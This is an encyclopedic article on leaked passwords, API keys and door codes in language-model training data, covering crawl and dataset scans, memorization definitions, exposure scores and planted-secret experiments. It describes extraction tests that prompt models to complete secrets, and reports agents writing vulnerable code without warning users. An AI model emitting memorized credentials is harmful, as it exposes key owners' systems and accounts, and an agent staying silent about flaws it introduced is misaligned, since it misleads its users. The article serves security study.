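# Passwords, API keys and access codes in AI training data

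## What a secret is and how it gets into training data

Large language models generate text and code by predicting what comes next. Developers train them on huge collections of web pages and source code, some of which contain passwords, API keys and other access codes that people published by mistake. A model can memorize one of these secrets and later output it to a stranger. It is hard to measure how often this happens, partly because a model can also make up a string that only looks like a key, and partly because many developers keep their training data private.

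### Kinds of secret

A *secret*, or *credential*, is any string that gives access to a system or a place. The most familiar kind is the password, which a person types to get into an account. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that an online service accepts from other programs. A program sends an API key with each request, and the service uses the key to decide whom to serve and whom to bill. A token usually stands for one user's permissions, and it often expires. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, API keys identify a project, while authentication tokens identify a person. A private key is the half of a cryptographic key pair that its owner keeps secret, and it decrypts whatever other people encrypt with the public half.

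Short access codes, such as a four-digit lobby door code, also count as secrets, though the software literature mostly ignores them. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) sorts hard-coded credentials (ones a programmer writes directly into a program's source) into eight categories, none of which is for door codes. Many door codes are *semi-private*, meaning that anyone can find them in a public source, such as an old event notice, although the holder did not mean them to spread.

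Whether a string is a secret depends on what it gives access to, and that can change. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to paste into a public web page, because they only identified a project for billing. Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, likewise tells developers that its keys do not control access to their data. Google later let the same keys give access to Gemini, its AI service. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) showed that a key properly published for a map could now expose uploaded files and run up the owner's bill. Gemini began rejecting unrestricted old-style keys on June 19, 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), and Google's *Using Gemini API keys* advises developers to treat a Gemini key like a password.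 A count of exposed Google keys in the same web pages therefore depends on the year it is made.

### From a source file to a training set

Most secrets become public through carelessness. A developer writes a key into a file to get a program running, then forgets to remove it before sharing the code, a mistake that Google's *Best practices for securely using API keys* warns about. Keys also leak through websites. A browser has to download a page's HTML and JavaScript, the code for its layout and behaviour, to display the page, so any visitor can read a key in that code.

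A web crawl can then copy the key from the page. Common Crawl is a public archive of web snapshots, which *AICC* (2025) describes as the de facto foundation of large training sets. Its WARC files hold the server's raw response, while its WET files hold only the body text without the HTML code, according to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). A key inside a page's JavaScript is therefore in the WARC file but should not be in the WET file.

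Many recent training sets start from the WARC files and run their own text extraction. One popular tool for this is Resiliparse, which, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation, keeps visible text but leaves out script elements and, by default, form fields. This step therefore removes many keys in website code. A key that a tutorial displays in a block of sample code can still get through, depending on the tool. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three extractors in *Beyond a Single Extractor* and found that jusText often drops code blocks, while Resiliparse and Trafilatura keep some of them. They also ran the output of all three through the same filters, and only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor, so two training sets built from one crawl can easily contain different secrets.

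Filtering comes next. In the pipeline that Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, describe, software drops adult sites by their address, sets aside pages in languages other than English, discards repetitive or low-quality pages and cuts boilerplate lines out of the rest. Then comes deduplication, the removal of repeated documents or passages: the software breaks paragraphs into short overlapping runs and drops a paragraph if too many of its runs have already turned up. Last, a classifier scores each document for quality. In a test on 100 billion tokens it kept about 27% of them. (These tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads, and have nothing to do with access tokens.)

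Any of these stages can remove a key, but only by accident, because none of them searches for secrets. Some developers add a search using a *secret scanner*, software that finds secrets by matching patterns, measuring randomness, trying a login or applying a trained model. They then either discard the file containing the secret or apply *redaction*, which replaces the secret with a placeholder and keeps the rest.

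Model developers copy source code directly from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. There is no HTML to strip away, so a key stays where the programmer left it. General quality filters remove few of these files. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, gathered 31,978 public code files containing strings in the format of six common kinds of secret, then applied the quality rules of StarCoder, an open project for training code models. Those rules, which cover things like line length and the share of letters in a file, removed about 4% of the files.

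Some secrets may enter training data without ever having been public. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies can also train on users' private code, their prompts and records of what coding agents did. Its example is one user's allegation that a coding tool uploaded whole project histories, which might still contain deleted credentials. This is weak evidence because the allegation concerns uploading, not training, but secrets could plausibly reach training data this way.

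### What it means to memorize a string

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, usually with byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains this method with an example. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. After many rounds, most common words are single tokens. A random key resembles no word, so it is typically split into many short pieces.

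Training then adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to each token, given everything before it. Write c for the code that precedes a key and s₁, s₂, …, sₘ for the tokens of the key. For each token, training pushes up

p(sᵢ | c, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

and the probability that the model outputs the whole key after c is the product of these terms. The objective treats a key like any other text. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a key has 35 characters and each is one token. A model that gives equal probability to 64 possible symbols at every step has a chance of 1 in 64³⁵ of producing the key. If training raises the probability of the right symbol to 99% at every step, the chance is 0.99³⁵, or about 70%.

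Real models show something like this pattern. Nie and colleagues recorded the probability StarCoder2-15B, an open code model, gave each token as it completed Google API keys. For 100 real keys, the probabilities were fairly low for the first few tokens, then climbed quickly to above 0.9 by the tenth. For keys the model had made up, many probabilities at that point were scattered between 0 and 0.9.

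*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of code-completion tools, gives the definition of memorization that fits secrets best. A string s is *extractable* from a model f if there are strings p₁ and p₂ such that the training data contain p₁, s and p₂ joined in that order, and f produces s when someone prompts it with p₁ and p₂. In a code file, p₁ is the text before the missing key and p₂ is the text after it. An *extraction test* is an attempt to make a trained model output secrets from its training data.

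Huang and colleagues divide memorized secrets into two kinds. If the tool fills the gap with the original key, they call the secret strongly memorized. If it fills the gap with another key from the training data, they call it weakly memorized. With that prompt, a weakly memorized key falls outside their own definition of extractable, even though weak memorization is arguably more worrying, since someone who has the original file usually has its key already.

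Nie and colleagues also describe a looser standard, approximate matching, which accepts an output within a set number of character changes of the training text. This makes sense for prose, but a key that is only approximately right won't work, even though it is evidence of memorization.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A *plausible secret* is a model output in the right format for a secret, whether or not it is real. Huang and colleagues test for plausibility by checking the string's format and randomness and rejecting obvious patterns and English words. An *invented secret*, one that the model made up, can pass all of these checks, so when a headline says that a model "leaked a key", the evidence may show only that the output looks like one.

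It takes more to show that the string was in the training data, which is what makes it a *memorized secret*. Outsiders cannot look inside the training set of a commercial product. Huang and colleagues searched GitHub instead and counted a hit as memorization. They call the result a lower bound, since the search misses old versions of files and side branches. It leans the other way too, if only slightly: a hit proves that a public copy exists, not that the developer trained on that copy. Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem with *planted secrets*, artificial ones that they put into the training data themselves. (Writers often call these canaries, and use the same word for a *benchmark marker*, a unique string published with a test set so that developers can filter its files out.)

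Sample keys in manuals may never have worked. Genuine keys stop working after *revocation*, when the service that issued them cancels them, and from then on it is generally impossible to tell from a failed login whether a key was cancelled or invented. A *live secret* is one that still works when somebody tries it. Calling a string a live secret is the strongest of the four claims and the one that goes out of date fastest.

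Published work confuses these claims. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, established the last claim carefully, counting a secret only if a login with it succeeded. But the title overstates what the study shows about the training data, because Leon scanned raw Common Crawl files, before any extraction or filtering, and had no access to the data that the Chinese company DeepSeek used. Several thousand of those keys have since stopped working because Truffle Security got the issuing services to cancel or replace them. Nie and colleagues call a secret "real" if it either works for a login or appears in a GitHub search, so their count of real secrets is not a count of live ones. The two working keys that Huang and colleagues obtained passed a login check, but they were examples from the public documentation of Stripe, a payment company,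 and their exposure harmed nobody.

### Randomness and lucky guesses

The less likely a model is to produce a matching key by a lucky guess, the stronger the case that it memorized the key. A code picked at random from N equally likely possibilities has log₂ N bits of randomness, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

Huang and colleagues list the format of a Google API key as a fixed prefix followed by 35 characters, each a letter in either case, a digit, a hyphen or an underscore. Each character is one of 64 symbols, or 6 bits, so the key has 35 × 6 = 210 bits and there are 2²¹⁰ possible keys, about 1.6 × 10⁶³. If a billion real keys exist and a model makes up a trillion, the expected number of matches is 10⁹ × 10¹² ÷ (1.6 × 10⁶³), or roughly 6 × 10⁻⁴³. This holds even though the made-up keys are far from random, because the issuer picked the real ones at random.

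The figure of 210 bits is an upper limit. Zhao and colleagues give a fixed prefix two characters longer, which leaves 33 free characters and 198 bits, still far too many to match by luck. A reply in the developer-forum thread *AQ. prefix API key returns 401* says that Google's AI Studio now issues only keys with a different prefix, so the calculation applies to the older format.

A four-digit door code has about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000). A single random guess at one door's code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so a correct first answer is decent evidence that the model got the code from somewhere. Few tests would be limited to one door and one guess. With 1,000 doors and ten different answers for each, random guessing would get about one code right on average. People also choose codes unevenly, favouring years and simple patterns, and a model can learn those preferences from text that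 never mentions the door.

Many secret scanners compute an "entropy" that measures how evenly characters are distributed within a string, rather than how unpredictable the process that produced it was, because they have access only to the string. For example, "0123456789" gets the highest possible score for a ten-character string, about 3.3 bits per character, even though it is easy to guess.

### Trained, prompted and retrieved secrets

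Even when a match can't be a coincidence, it shows only that the string reached the model somehow, possibly through the prompt. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) identified 34 distinct API keys that users had pasted into 84 conversations in WildCode, a collection of chatbot conversations about code. Some keys in the collection still worked. A model that repeats a key from earlier in the same conversation is copying it, and the key reaches training data from there only if the operator stores the conversation and later trains on it.

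Models that can search the web or open files can also expose secrets through retrieval. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, reported that users of Microsoft's Copilot could access files from GitHub repositories that had briefly been public but were now private. Its summary attributed this to training. A search index holding old copies would look the same to users and would more easily explain how whole files came back intact.

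Deleting the stored copy of a retrieved secret stops it from coming back, but deleting a web page after training doesn't change what the model learned from it. An extraction test therefore needs a fresh conversation with search and file access switched off, or its results will include secrets that the model never learned. The distinction matters less to the owner of a key, because revoking the key makes it useless however the model got it.

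## What scans of web and code collections have found

A model can memorize only what it trained on, so much of the evidence about secrets comes from searches of the web pages and code that developers collect for training. Two companies have run most of the large searches: Truffle Security, which makes the open-source secret scanner TruffleHog, and GitGuardian, which has tracked leaks on GitHub since 2021. Both sell secret detection, so they have a commercial interest in reporting alarming numbers.

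### Common Crawl

Leon, working for Truffle Security, scanned the Common Crawl archive for December 2024, which holds 2.67 billion pages in 400 terabytes of compressed data. Twenty servers ran TruffleHog on the archive's 90,000 files. TruffleHog tested each suspected secret on the matching service and found 11,908 that still worked, of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970.

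Some press reports gave the wrong number of affected pages. SC Media UK's *Common Crawl LLM Training Dataset Exposes Thousands of API Keys, Passwords* put it at 2.76 billion, more than the archive contains. The Stack, a technology news site that shares its name with a code dataset, correctly reported 2.76 million.

About 63% of the secrets were on more than one page, and the average secret appeared on about 230 pages. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Websites usually build many pages from one template, which probably explains most of the repetition. Leon also found software firms that had used a single key on several clients' sites. The repetition matters because models memorize repeated strings more readily.

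Mailchimp, an email marketing service, accounted for the most secrets, with nearly 1,500 different keys. Developers had written them into web forms and JavaScript when they should have kept them on the server. One page contained 17 working Slack webhooks, which are addresses that let a program post to a chat channel. The site used them to sort visitors' messages by topic.

Leon scanned raw pages, so the results don't show what DeepSeek's models, or anyone else's, were trained on. The Mailchimp keys were in scripts and form fields, which text extraction mostly removes, so a training set made from this archive probably contains fewer than 11,908 live secrets, perhaps far fewer.

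Live secrets are only some of the strings that a model could memorize. The login test excluded keys that their owners had cancelled and secrets that TruffleHog had no way to try, such as a password for a company's internal website or the code for a lobby door. Leon writes that unverified strings resembling secrets far outnumbered the verified ones. A model trains on cancelled keys just as it does on working ones, so 11,908 is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the number of secrets that a model could have learned from this crawl. To find that number, someone would have to scan the text that remains after extraction and filtering.

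### Public code on GitHub

Academic researchers were measuring leaks on GitHub before large language models became popular. For *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves scanned billions of files and found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. According to the summary in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues, 2025), thousands of new secrets appeared every day, and many stayed public for weeks or longer.

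Ordinary passwords are harder to count than API keys because they have no fixed format. Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognize them and found 142,479 passwords in 64,045 repositories, according to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026).

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) is the main source on the current scale of the problem. GitGuardian monitors public commits, the saved sets of changes that developers upload to GitHub. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits, 34% more secrets than in 2024. The total rose because people published 43% more commits, while the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

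GitGuardian's count is looser than Leon's. It includes "generic" secrets, such as passwords, that a trained model identifies from context. GitGuardian also counts many kinds of secret without requiring a successful login. It found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, but only 2,117 of them (8.8%) had passed a login test.

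The 34% increase also depends on a recount. GitGuardian's previous edition reported 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, a figure that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes and labels as a vendor's own measurement. The 2025 total is only about 21% higher than that figure. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false positives and reprocessed its data back to 2021, and the 34% growth rate implies a revised 2024 total of roughly 21.4 million. Totals for different years are therefore comparable only if they come from the same edition.

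### Commits written with Claude Code

In its report, GitGuardian counted a leaked secret in 3.2% of 2025 commits that list Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This is the report's most widely quoted comparison.

For this comparison, GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits from their metadata and leaves out repositories with extreme leak rates. Its methodology describes no matching by project type, programming language or developer experience, all of which could greatly affect leak rates. For example, building a chatbot requires a key for the model and perhaps others for a database and a search service, while tidying up a sorting library requires none. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of leaked secret in 2025 belonged to AI services, which suggests that many new projects needed such keys. If people disproportionately used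 Claude Code for these projects, its commits would contain more leaked secrets even if the agent handled keys as carefully as a person would.

From April onward, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as the baseline, so the leak rate per line may have been about the same for both. The data also can't show whether the agent or its user put a leaked key in the file. GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap in leaks per commit as simply a failure of the tool, because developers decide what to publish.

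GitGuardian's published figures for Claude Code don't quite agree. The yearly average is 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000 commits, but the monthly series peaks at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and falls to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, and the much larger number of commits late in the year (2.16 million in December, against 22 in January) should pull it down further. Perhaps GitGuardian filtered the two sets of figures differently. The monthly series is more useful because it shows that the gap between Claude Code and human commits had closed by the end of 2025.

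### Source files of scientific papers

Scientists also leak secrets, though much less often. Authors who upload a paper to the preprint archive arXiv generally have to include its LaTeX source, the marked-up text that software turns into the PDF. The source can contain comments that don't appear in the PDF, and authors may forget that anyone can download them.

Dubniczky and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 submissions, about 3.6% of the archive. They collected more than 12 million comments and discarded the empty and repetitive ones, leaving about 6.6 million. They used an open-weight language model, Qwen-2.5 72B, to look for sensitive passages, and searched separately for strings with known formats. After checking the credentials by hand, they had 47 usernames with passwords, 2 keys for Amazon's cloud service and 5 web tokens. The paper's abstract mentions hundreds of exposed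 credentials, which is true only if the term includes things like share links. The researchers found nearly 650 links to private files and folders, and about two thirds of the linked content opened without a further login.

For ethical reasons, the team did not test any of the passwords, so nobody knows how many still worked. Because the sample was random, a rough estimate for the whole archive is about 1,300 username-and-password pairs in 2.8 million papers. Training data built from the PDFs, or from source files with the comments removed, would contain almost none of these pairs.

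### Datasets made for training

More recent scans have searched collections that people assembled specifically to train models. This removes much of the guesswork in the Common Crawl result.

The widest search, described in Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, set out to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and training data. It finished about 670,000 of about 815,000 dataset repositories and found 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets. Fewer than 1% of the scanned datasets contained a live secret that TruffleHog could detect, but they included some of the best-known training sets. The Stack, a huge collection of public code, and its derivatives contained 51,571 live secrets. The Dolma family, which the Allen Institute for AI made for training its open models, had 28,110.

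Leon's scan did not show whether secrets survive extraction and filtering. Dolma's web text has been through both, and some live secrets evidently remained, though an unknown share of the 28,110 came from code. Ayrey found that keys from The Stack also appeared in the web portions of Dolma 3.

Finding a key in a dataset doesn't prove that a model trained on it, because developers often use only part of a dataset or clean it again before training. The copy that Ayrey scanned may also differ from the one they used. The scan provides no direct evidence about the training data of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama, whose developers don't publish it.

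Data is also copied between datasets. About 44% of the secrets were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. Two nearly identical uploads of an educational subset of The Stack contained the same 19,977 keys. Adding up the counts for individual datasets would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of leaks.

Most of the secrets belonged to people whose code or web pages someone else had scraped. For example, of the 787 live Hugging Face access tokens the scan found, Ayrey traced about 700 to material scraped from elsewhere and only 63 to owners who had leaked their own token in their own dataset.

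The damage these secrets could do varies widely. The scan found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the databases had names suggesting tutorials and hobby projects. The median database on MongoDB, a popular database system, held 2.8 megabytes, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. The scan also found 349 working GitHub tokens, 223 of which could be used to change code in their owners' repositories.

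Truffle Security then scanned a single code collection, The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that all 543,699 still worked when the company tested them in July 2026. The crawl for the dataset had ended in August 2025, so every key had kept working for at least eleven months after it. Half had been public for more than two years. The collection contains only the latest version of each repository's main branch, so it omits keys that were deleted before the crawl, even if they remain in the project's history.

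The 543,699 secrets appeared in 1,103,438 places, or about two places each, compared with 230 pages per secret in Common Crawl. A typical leaked key in code may therefore be harder for a model to memorize than one in a website template, although text extraction is more likely to remove the website key before training. Quality filters remove few code files, so most of the keys in code would probably remain in the training data unless the developer searched for secrets and redacted them.

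### Chat logs and agent transcripts

Chatbot conversations are a newer source of leaks. Someone pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains, into a conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation became part of WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets, according to Ayrey. A Brazilian lending company's cloud key leaked in a similar way through another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

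Counts from chat logs need manual checking. For example, the search that found the 34 keys users pasted into WildCode first flagged 209 conversations. *WildCode Revisited* reports that, on inspection, only 111 of these contained real secrets.

Transcripts of coding agents could contain more passwords and keys. An agent reads files and runs commands, and its log records the results, so a key can end up in the log without anyone typing it into a chat. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* explains how users can upload the raw session files from Claude Code and two other agents as public datasets.

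Researchers who release such transcripts differ in how they handle the risk. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Its creators used TruffleHog to remove credentials before release, so the published transcripts can't show how many the originals contained. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) released 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, including the agents' commands and the output. It leaves personal details such as email addresses out of the user records, but describes no search for secrets. The logs were already public on GitHub, one page at a time, but packaging them as a dataset makes them much easier to train on.

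Nobody seems to have published a count of live secrets in agent transcripts alone. Ayrey's scan would have covered any transcripts that were on Hugging Face at the time, but the results don't list them separately. The closest count comes from posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings in the format of an API key, posted by 101 agents. The researchers only matched patterns, so the strings may not be real keys.

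### Which figures can be compared

| Collection | Study | Method | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, December 2024 | Leon | TruffleHog with login test | Different live secrets | 11,908 in 2.67 billion pages |
| Public Hugging Face datasets | Ayrey | TruffleHog with login test | Different live secrets | 221,303 in 6,003 datasets |
| The Stack v3 | Truffle Security | Scan with login test | Different live secrets | 543,699 in 58.5 billion files |
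| Public GitHub commits, 2025 | GitGuardian | Patterns and trained models | New secrets, live or not | 28.65 million in 1.94 billion commits |
| arXiv source files | Dubniczky and colleagues | Language model and patterns, then manual check | Passwords, keys and tokens, none tried | 54 in 100,000 papers |
| WildCode chat logs | *WildCode Revisited* | Patterns, then manual check | Different keys pasted by users | 34 in 84 conversations |
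| Moltbook posts | *Agents in the Wild* | Patterns only | Matching strings | 572 from 101 agents |

Only Truffle Security's three scans count the same thing. Comparing their totals still requires adjusting for the size of each collection, and the totals overlap because many Hugging Face datasets derive from Common Crawl or GitHub.

The fairest comparison is between Common Crawl, with about 4.5 live secrets per million pages, and The Stack v3, with about 9.3 per million files. The true gap could be wider, because Leon tested the web keys within about three months, while owners of the code keys had nearly a year or more to cancel them. But the scanner may also have recognized more kinds of key by the time of the code scan, which would raise the measured rate for code. Public code seems to be at least as rich in live secrets as raw web pages, and to lose fewer of them on the way to a training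 set. The Hugging Face total can't be converted to a similar rate, since one dataset file can hold millions of documents.

GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million secrets isn't comparable to any of these numbers. It includes secrets that nobody has shown to work and secrets that developers deleted a minute after adding them. It also covers a single year of changes, while The Stack v3 is a snapshot of what remained after many years.

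### Do leaked keys in training data lead to more leaks?

Some people worry about a feedback loop in which models trained on code with hard-coded keys produce similar code, developers publish it, and later crawls collect it, making the next generation of models even more likely to do the same. On the first step, Leon writes that exposure to such code "likely contributes" to models' suggesting hard-coded keys, along with other training data, later fine-tuning and the user's prompt. Pawel Bulowski of the automotive software company Aptiv made a stronger claim to The Stack, saying that models trained on exposed keys come to treat them as common practice.

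Training on code that contains hard-coded keys plausibly leads models to produce such code. Models imitate the style of their training data, and Truffle Security had already found several whose output recommended hard-coding keys. But none of these studies tested the cause directly, which would mean training two models on the same data, with the hard-coded keys removed for one, and comparing the code they write. Hard-coding a key is also the quickest way to get a program running, and beginners did it long before they could copy code from a model.

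The loop also requires models to increase the number of real keys that people publish, and this step is weaker. When a model hard-codes a key, it usually writes a placeholder or an invented value, which does no harm until somebody replaces it with a real key and publishes the file. GitGuardian has the best available data on this step.

Those data suggest that the effect was small in 2025. Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of the commits that GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. At the average rate, they would have accounted for about 0.4% of leaks, so the excess was about half a percent of the year's total. These figures cover only one tool, and agents write much more code now. But Claude Code's leak rate fell to the human level by December, which GitGuardian links to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The newer model was presumably trained on newer data, so a strong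 feedback loop should have pushed the rate up.

Truffle Security sorted the live keys in The Stack v3 by the year in which someone last changed the file. It found 3.72 per million files for 2014, 9.54 for 2022 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. Most of that rise came before AI coding tools were in wide use. Part of it may also be due to owners having had eleven years to cancel a key from 2014 and much less time to cancel one from 2025. Even if developers had leaked keys at a constant rate, newer files would contain more live keys per million.

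Evidence about other security flaws gives the worry somewhat more support. In *SWE-chat*, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by people alone. The flaws included ways to insert commands into a program or database query, but the study has no separate rate for hard-coded keys. As with GitGuardian's comparison, people may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves.

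Agents can also pick up insecure coding practices from the project they are working on, without retraining. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave five agents 40 programming tasks in C and C++, half set in secure code and half in matching insecure code. When the agents wrote vulnerable code, they rarely warned the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of cases, and three of the agents never did. Yet agents could often spot the flaw when asked to review their work. An agent that finds keys written into a project's existing files might well add new ones the same way, but the study didn't test this.

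AI tools can also lead to leaked keys in ways that don't depend on the model's coding style. Setup guides for Model Context Protocol servers often have users put a key directly in a configuration file, and GitGuardian blames these guides for some of the leaks it found in such files. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes how coding agents can expose keys typed into terminal commands. These keys used to stay in a history file on the developer's own computer, but an agent may save the command among its working files in the project folder. A developer who then publishes the whole folder as a software package also publishes the key. Later crawls can collect keys leaked in either way.

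## Experiments with planted secrets

A scan can find a key in a collection of text, but it can't show that a model learned it. Researchers can test for this by planting secrets in the training data, because they then know what each string was, how many copies the model was trained on, and when. They can also make sure that each one exists nowhere else.

Planting secrets also gives researchers a baseline. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) treats memorization as a causal effect: how much better a model predicts a text after training on it than it would have without that training. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same model. But if a researcher draws the planted code at random, the model's predictions of the codes that weren't drawn are a fair substitute for the missing outcome, because a model that never saw the planted code shouldn't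 be expected to predict it any better than the others.

### The exposure score

The method comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a US social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small neural network on the text, with about 600,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits of the social security number, the network filled in the rest.

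To compare models, they needed a score, which they called *exposure*. A researcher picks one code at random from a set R of possible codes and plants it in a fixed sentence. After training, the researcher uses the model to calculate the probability of that sentence with each code in R, then sorts the codes from most to least likely. The planted code's place in the list is its rank, and

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank,

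where |R| is the number of possible codes.

A nine-digit code has a billion possible values, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 − 0 = 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Its exposure is 1 if it ranks halfway down the list and 0 if it ranks last. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone trying codes in the model's order would need.

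The score also shows how likely a result would be by chance. If the model never saw the code, the code's rank is random, and the probability of an exposure of k or more is 1 in 2ᵏ. An exposure of 3 or more would occur one time in eight, and an exposure of 20 or more about one time in a million. When Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit code, it ranked first among the billion possible codes, and most of the runners-up differed from it by only a few digits.

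Long codes have too many possible values to rank them all, so the researchers score a random sample and fit a curve to estimate how many codes would score better than the planted one. A sample of a million can directly measure exposure only up to about 20, so for a 210-bit Google key almost the whole scale would have to be extrapolated. The estimate can also exceed the theoretical maximum. It still worked well for codes of about 30 bits. The researchers could always recover the planted code when its estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

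*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that exposure values depend on the set of possible codes. A test on real secrets in *The Secret Sharer* illustrates this. The researchers trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a US energy company whose correspondence a regulator had released. They recovered three of ten social security and credit card numbers in the emails, which showed that models also memorize secrets that nobody planted. They recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 but not a card number with an exposure of 36. An exposure of 32 is above the maximum of 29.9 for a nine-digit social security number, while 36 is below the maximum of about 53 for a 16-digit card number.

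### High exposure and actual output

A model can rank a planted code as the most likely one without ever outputting it. In the nine-digit experiment, the model's most likely first digit was 0, but the planted code began with 2, so always choosing the most likely next digit would have produced the wrong first digit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* therefore measures both whether the model's response contains the planted code and how the code's probability compares with those of the alternatives. The comparison can reveal memorization too weak to appear in any response.

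Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) prove that a model can resist membership inference and still output training text, and that a model can be vulnerable to membership inference without outputting training text. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability, while extracting the text depends on how high that probability ended up.

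If training makes a random 210-bit key a million times more likely, it has left an unmistakable trace, but the model still has only about a 1 in 2¹⁹⁰ chance of producing the key. A door code that follows a popular pattern may have been likely from the start, so training on one more event notice that contains it changes its probability little. Yet a visitor who asks the model for the code may well get it. Liu and colleagues propose measuring the risk directly, as the average number of queries needed to extract a protected passage from the model.

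### Repetition and the size of the training set

Early experiments differed widely in how many copies of a secret a model needed to memorize it. In *The Secret Sharer*, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a planted number after four insertions. The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on over a billion word sequences. A phrase of random words reached an exposure of only 10 after 10,000 insertions, and the phrases inserted least often showed no sign of being memorized.

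These results are closer than they look, because four copies in 100,000 is one in 25,000, and 10,000 copies in a billion is one in 100,000. Many of the smaller models also went through their data repeatedly, so even a code inserted once appeared many times during training. When the researchers planted one phrase five times in Wikipedia text, models of similar quality had very different exposures depending on their training settings.

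Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, reported that memorization grows with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. All three relationships are log-linear, so doubling any of the three adds a roughly constant amount. But this study looked at text that was already in the training data, where repeated passages may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, a licence notice is both common and easy to predict.

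In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these influences by planting text during full-scale pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each model, they trained a second one on the same data with book passages, test questions and biographies of fictional people inserted. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web documents that matched the inserted texts so that these counts would be accurate.

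With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole training set, and they recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text. Their abstract uses a password as its example, but they planted no passwords. The closest thing to an API key in their data is a random identifier in each fictional biography.

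Dilution works only if the added text doesn't contain more copies of the secret. If a key is in a website's template, crawling five times as many of that site's pages collects about five times as many copies of it. A key in a single abandoned repository would become rarer as the training set grew.

The number of copies at which memorization appears also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages planted in the smaller training set, four copies measurably raised the probability that the 8-billion-parameter model gave the text, but it took 16 copies for the model to reproduce passages word for word at a detectable rate.

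### Model size and training order

The larger *Hubble* model memorized more than the smaller one at every level of repetition, and its memorization became detectable with fewer copies. Lesci and colleagues found a similar result without planting anything. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from throughout training, and compared how predictions changed for passages that were in a model's training data and passages that were not. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The pattern was stable enough across sizes that a larger model's behaviour could be predicted from a smaller one's.

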